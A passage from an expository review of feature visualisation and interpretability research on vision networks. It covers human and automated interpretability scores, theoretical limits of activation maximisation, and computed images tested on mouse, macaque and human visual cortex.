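Zimmermann and colleagues also picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, then gave the task to 236 crowd workers. As they had predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

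They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54.

When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score peaked after one pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that simple detectors, such as those for colours, develop first and later give way to more complex ones. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a good score may mean only that the photographs that activate a unit most look alike.

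Automated scoring is less settled for the features of sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted OpenAI's simulation test to images. A program captions each part of an image so that a language model can work from text. The language model describes a feature from five images that strongly activate it, and the test uses ten other images.

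In September 2026 they reported that the usual measures of autoencoder quality did not correlate with this score or with one another. These measures include reconstruction accuracy, sparsity, and the Monosemanticity Score, an earlier measure that people had helped to validate. The simulation score often fails to expose descriptions that are too broad, because half of its ten test images strongly excite the feature and the other half are random.

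### Choosing by elimination

Colin and colleagues noticed that participants might be able to do the forced-choice task without understanding the unit. If all nine low-activation images show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, a participant can choose the other photograph after learning only that the unit is not a corn detector. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had said that the low-activation images were important to their decisions.

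To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the high-activation photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, and kept the low-activation photographs. The mid-ranked photographs should reveal almost nothing about the feature, so people should have scored 50% if the task measured only their understanding of it.

| Network | Original task (2023) | With uninformative images | Difference |
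|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

Both control scores, from 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, were significantly above chance. A score of 83% for ResNet-50 is 33 points above chance, but not all of that reflects understanding, because people could get ten of those points with images that showed almost nothing about the feature.

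The correction also reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. (Colin and colleagues give its lead over the baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores.)

However, the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50's baseline leaves room for an improvement of 40 points, and participants achieved 23 of them, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, they achieved 26.4 of a possible 46.4 points, or 56.9%. By this calculation, the networks are practically tied. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference is not reliable evidence of which network is easier to interpret.

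The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because its formula includes similarity to the low-activation images. Suppose both new photographs in the earlier example have a similarity of 0.4 to the high-activation images, so those images don't help in choosing between them. The differences become 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of a correct answer is still *σ*(1), or 73%.

But elimination probably doesn't explain why photographs beat computed images. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single high-activation image and no low-activation ones, people still scored higher with photographs than with computed images, 73% to 65%. The control does undermine the absolute scores and comparisons between networks whose baselines differ.

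### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without a wrong photograph to eliminate. Both begin with three hints about a feature: an image computed with MACO, the nine photographs that excite the feature most, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. The participant then does one of the following:

- **Localizability:** click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be most active.
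- **Semanticity:** write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which companies train on very large datasets to be used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

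The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on each model's final representation. To choose comparable features, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 photographs for every model and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

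To score a click, they used a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap that is cooler than the clicked spot, and *m* the share that is cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if the spot is cooler than average
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

If the heat is concentrated in a small area, *m* might be 0.8. A click on a spot hotter than 90% of the image then scores 0.75, and a click on one hotter than 60% scores 0.375. A click on a spot with average heat always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average only 0.35 in this example, because most of the image is cooler than average. Correcting for this would probably widen the gaps between models, because the most concentrated features also tended to get the highest scores.

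They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
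|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all four on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident with DINOv2, but it had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement. As with the computed images in 2023, participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

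The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the attribution method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from more than six points to about one and a half. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than ViT-B is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact order of the other models.

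People may also be able to score well on the click task by clicking on the main object in every photograph, especially as Colin and colleagues chose features that matter for recognising objects. A similar shortcut worked in the 2021 test, where people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and choosing the copy with the main object uncovered did even better. Testing people without the three hints would show how much of the click task score comes from this shortcut. The description task is less open to it, and its results mostly agree with those of the click task.

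Models scored higher when their features were active in small, well-defined areas, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. A small area gives people something definite to point to or name. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

Across six models, Colin and colleagues observed correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 between interpretability and accuracy on ImageNet. None was significant, and they conclude that the two are largely independent. But six models are too few for correlations of this size to be significant, and the data are just as compatible with the moderate negative correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks.

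Every participant saw the MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the 2026 scores don't show how much the MACO image contributed. People may have relied on it, ignored it or occasionally been misled by it. To find out, researchers would need to give the same click and description tasks to groups who see only some of the hints.

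## Does the computed image show how natural inputs are processed?

People who have seen a unit's computed images can predict, with moderate success, which photographs will excite it, but this doesn't show whether the network processes both kinds of image in the same way. The output neuron for "cat" adds up evidence from thousands of earlier neurons, and many combinations give the same total. A photograph might reach a high score through neurons that respond to fur, whiskers and eyes, while a computed image might reach it through neurons that rarely respond to real cats. The computed image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats.

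### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). They studied output neurons, because each one has a known class, and used the method from *Feature Visualization* to compute ten images for each of ten random classes. They then did the following for each layer:

1. Record every neuron's activation for two images.
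2. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the neurons come in the same order of activation for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
3. Average the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (*s*ₛₐₘₑ), pairs of photographs from different classes (*s*ₒₜₕₑᵣ), and pairs made up of a computed image and a photograph of its class (*s*).
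4. Convert the last of these averages into a score:

(*s* − *s*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (*s*ₛₐₘₑ − *s*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)

Suppose that in one layer the correlation averages 0.6 for two cat photographs and 0.2 for a cat and something else. If it averages 0.24 for a computed image of a cat and a cat photograph, the score is (0.24 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the computed image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another.

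The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a computed cat were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues would accept a mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. The later rise in similarity is also only weakly reassuring, because the search maximises the output neuron and the last layers feed directly into it.

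One possible explanation is that computed images are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks are 10–15% less accurate, and NINCO has photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between two photographs of the same class from either collection than between a computed image and a photograph of its class. A modest change of subject or style therefore can't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, though, that computed images may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

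The layout of the images may also lower the score. The comparison covers individual neurons, so it depends on where each pattern appears. If a computed image repeats a cat's eye everywhere and a photograph shows the eyes only near the centre, the same channel is active for both, but at different positions. Comparing the average activation of each channel would help show how much of the gap comes from layout.

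Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is strong for the method and network they tested, but they tested only ten classes in one network from 2014, which isn't enough to show that the conclusion holds for every method.

### Computed images that pass the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that starts from a photograph and strengthens a chosen feature in it, with penalties that keep the image natural. Activations for the resulting images correlated more closely with those for natural images than the natural images' activations did with one another. This is possible because an image can be more typical of a group than its members are, much as an average face can resemble each face more than two random faces resemble each other.

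Starting from a photograph makes a good score easier to reach. This may not fully explain the good scores, since some of the altered images scored well for their class without staying close to their original photographs. Very strong penalties gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers.

A good score still doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit detects only grass and its computed image shows a realistic cow in a field, the image will score well even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. Top-activating photographs also score well, because they are real photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

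### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also studied what even a perfect search could establish. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where *x* is a list of numbers that also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the search always succeeds and provides four things:

Φ(*f*) = (least exciting input, most exciting input, *f*ₘᵢₙ, *f*ₘₐₓ)

An observer then uses Φ(*f*) to predict the activation for every other input. The observer can simply guess the midpoint, (*f*ₘᵢₙ + *f*ₘₐₓ)/2, every time. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range, and it doesn't depend on what the pictures show.

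The theorem is that, for several broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule *g* the observer uses, and whatever function *f* in the class they start from, the class contains a function *f*′ with the same extremes, Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*), for which

max over *x* of |*f*′(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≥ (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2

The classes include all neural networks, and even all functions that only rise or only fall. Two rising functions of a single input show why:

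| Input *x* | *x*¹⁰ | 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 0 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between 0 and 1, the functions *x*¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a perfect search returns the same result for both. But a unit that follows the first responds only to inputs very close to 1, whereas a unit that follows the second responds strongly to almost all inputs. At *x* = 0.5, any single prediction of the response is wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them. The proof uses functions made of straight pieces, which can differ by the whole range at the midpoint.

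A second theorem covers an easier question: whether a new activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. At *x* = 0.5, the two functions in the table give opposite answers. The extremes guarantee a correct answer only when the observer already knows a good deal about the function:

| What the observer already knows | Is a correct answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| The function comes from a neural network | No |
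| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex, so its slope never decreases | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

If a function of one input rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it has to be *f*(*x*) = *x*. This slope limit would exclude both functions in the earlier table, which reach a slope of 10. With a limit of 2 or more, however, the observer again has no guarantee of doing better than the halfway guess.

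The result for weighted sums depends on which inputs the search allows. The best input for the neuron with weights (3, 4, 0) was proportional to its weights only because the search fixed the input's length. If each value can instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best input has a 1 in the first two places and any value in the third, which shows the signs of the first two weights but not their sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a constraint to the search could make the prediction reliable again for functions of this kind.

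### The scope of the theorems

The theorems show that no guarantee can hold for every function in a class. They don't show that most visualisations are misleading. A rule for reading the pictures may work well for one unit and fail for another with the same extremes, and the theorems don't show how often training produces each kind of unit.

These results therefore don't contradict the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could plausibly learn, but they leave open what happens in the typical case.

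The error in the theorem is also the error at the single worst input, which might be an image nobody would show the network. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for averaged errors, but with constants that depend on the number of input values, which is large for an image. (The two functions in the example do differ by 0.82 on average.) For real units, measured predictions are therefore better evidence than the theorems. The theorems establish that such measurements are necessary, because the picture alone can't show how the unit behaves on other inputs.

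Geirhos and colleagues showed that whoever controls a model can alter its visualisations without noticeably changing its normal behaviour. This is a further problem when someone examines a network they did not build.

### Adding evidence or structure

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, not for confirming a conclusion about it. Carter and colleagues' baseball experiment is a good example, because they got an idea from the computed pictures and then tested it on photographs.

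Geirhos and colleagues also advise combining computed images with examples from a dataset, as Olah and colleagues had done. But a few top-activating examples have much the same limitation as a computed maximum, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere.

Examples at intermediate strengths would help more. The function *x*¹⁰ reaches an activation of 0.5 at *x* = 0.93, while 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ reaches it at *x* = 0.07, so one image with half the maximum activation would be enough to tell these two units apart.

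Sampling images from Zhou and colleagues' tilted distribution, instead of computing a single maximum, also gives more points on the unit's function, especially if the viewer sees the activation each image produces. But a finite set of samples can still miss part of what the unit does.

Another approach is to build networks whose units are easier to summarise. If a unit's activation were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient would be the same for every image. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units closer to linear are easier to interpret, using 84 units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people could predict activations. Starting from each unit's 20 top-activating photographs, they ran a search for 512 steps and recorded how much the gradient's direction changed between steps.

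Units whose gradients changed direction less in the first few steps of the search tended to have higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker when the researchers included later steps, and a different measure of how straight the search's path was had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call this very preliminary evidence. The experiment did not test whether making a network more linear improves its pictures.

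Networks trained to resist adversarial examples are a more practical candidate, because their activations tend to change less abruptly as the image changes. The theory suggests this should make the extremes more informative, which fits the advantage Zimmermann and colleagues found for computed images of such a network.

### Computed images shown to living neurons

In an artificial network, anyone can check how strongly a computed image excites a neuron. For a living brain, researchers usually compute the image from a model of the neuron, so they must then test whether the real neuron responds to it. Three studies in 2019 either ran this test or used the neuron's responses to guide the search for an image.

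In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz, with several colleagues, studied the primary visual cortex of five awake mice. Their procedure was:

1. Show a mouse 5,100 photographs and record more than 2,000 neurons.
2. Train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. Choose 150 neurons that respond reliably and that the model predicts reasonably well.
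4. Overnight, start from random images and compute the image that most excites each of these neurons in the model.
5. On the following days, show the computed images to the same mouse and record the same neurons.

They gave the images the same average brightness and contrast, so a computed image couldn't win merely by being brighter. For comparison, they also showed the neurons several other kinds of image:

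| Comparison image | Neurons that responded more to the computed image | Significantly more to the computed image | Significantly more to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| The best striped patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| The best of 5,000 natural images, cropped to match | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

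The search in the model had evidently found images that affect real neurons. Many of these images had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which is evidence against the common view that cells in this part of the brain respond best to simple striped patches. The advantage over natural images was less consistent, and it might shrink if the researchers searched a larger collection of natural images.

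Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used the internal activations of AlexNet to predict activity at recording sites in macaque area V4, a later stage of visual processing. They then used computed images to push activity at these sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They could also control sites separately to an unprecedented degree, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, though they describe the control as not yet perfect.

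"Naturally occurring" depends on the images the researchers used for comparison. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, the naturalistic set had 640 grey-scale pictures of computer-rendered objects on random natural backgrounds. Other scenes might excite the same sites more than these pictures did.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran an evolutionary search like XDream's, guided by the firing of neurons in alert macaques rather than by a predictive model. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some looked like animals or people the monkeys knew, although the image generator may have contributed to the likeness.

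These experiments show that a computed image can strongly excite a real neuron. Unlike the layer-by-layer check, they don't compare the activity leading up to the response with the activity a natural scene would cause.

### Images for regions of the human brain

Functional MRI measures human brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and each point of the scan covers a great many neurons. An earlier study, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used a predictive model to choose the 40 photographs out of 72,000 that should activate a brain region most. It also tested synthetic images, and the measured activity matched the intended pattern well.

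*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) instead followed the gradient from random noise, without an image generator. The researchers passed film clips through Inception V3, a photograph classifier, and used its activations to predict people's brain responses to the same clips. They then computed images for five regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, and areas that respond to bodies and scenes.

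Two people viewed the images in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images computed for them. The difference was statistically significant in four of the ten cases, and only the face area showed a significant difference in both people. In a further test, Shinkle and Lescroart computed images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The images produced significantly higher responses in three of the five target regions, including the face area.

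Shinkle and Lescroart found that images computed for a brain region activated it more than images computed for other regions did, even in people whose data were not used to build the model. They did not compare the computed images with photographs, so the results don't show whether the computed images produce stronger responses than photographs do.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made the comparison with photographs, but only inside a model. TRIBE v2, a brain encoder, predicts fMRI responses from the activations of a second network, which was trained on video. For each of seven brain regions, they maximised the region's average predicted activation minus the average for the rest of the cortex.

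The pictures for early visual areas contained small edges, and those for later areas had larger curves. Pictures for an area that responds to motion contained streaks, although the search produced only still images. Pictures for the face area had eyes, noses and mouths. The search used no image generator, so the faces could not have come from a generator's training on faces.

| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
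|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Computed image | 0.339 |

The computed image activated the predicted face area about four times as strongly as the photograph did. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing and measured no real brains, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how the model behaves. They found that the image with the highest activation was not necessarily the most face-like. In their main display, they replaced one result with the clearest face their method had produced, so the display is a less reliable guide to typical results.

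Bladon and Bent's comparison of colour and grey images shows that activation is a poor measure of picture quality. A colour image reached an activation of 0.343, almost the same as the grey one, but had a layer of fine texture over the face. They think the search added this texture because it raised the activation in ways unrelated to faces.

### Extreme images and normal function

A computed image can contain real information about how a neuron responds to less extreme images. In the mouse experiment, Walker and Sinz searched only 5,000 photographs, yet the natural patches that most excited a neuron looked strikingly like its computed image. This resemblance would be absent if the neuron's strongest possible response were unrelated to its responses to natural images. Ponce and colleagues found that a new image's similarity to the evolved image helped to predict the neuron's response.

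How many natural images produce a response near the peak depends on how quickly the response falls away from it. In the model of mouse neurons, only 1.6% of natural images produced more than half the activation of the computed image, and only 0.04% produced more than three quarters. These neurons behave more like *x*¹⁰ than like 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰, though both functions peak at *x* = 1. If all values of *x* between 0 and 1 are equally common, *x*¹⁰ exceeds half its maximum for 7% of them, and 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ does so for 93%. The computed images alone could not have shown this, because it depends on the responses to natural images.

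Other neurons respond in a graded way to most images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes computing the least and most exciting images for such neurons in macaques, and searching more than a million natural images for those that excited each neuron least and most. Weak responses revealed aspects of a neuron's selectivity that the strongest responses did not. A single most exciting image may also fail to show the variety of things that excite a neuron. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the mouse procedure to find different images that excite the same neuron, and so identify changes that do not affect its response.

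A model that predicts ordinary responses well can still be wrong about extreme ones. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares two models of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. One used an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other a robust version, trained to resist adversarial examples. They predicted responses to natural images almost equally well, but differed greatly when the researchers used them to compute images meant to produce chosen levels of firing. With the robust model's images, the neurons' firing rose and fell as predicted.

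The fourfold result for the face area therefore needs to be tested on people, even if TRIBE v2 accurately predicts their responses to ordinary films. Testing a series of images with gradually increasing predicted activation would be more informative than testing the strongest image alone, because it would show whether the model is right at the levels ordinary faces produce and where its predictions begin to fail.
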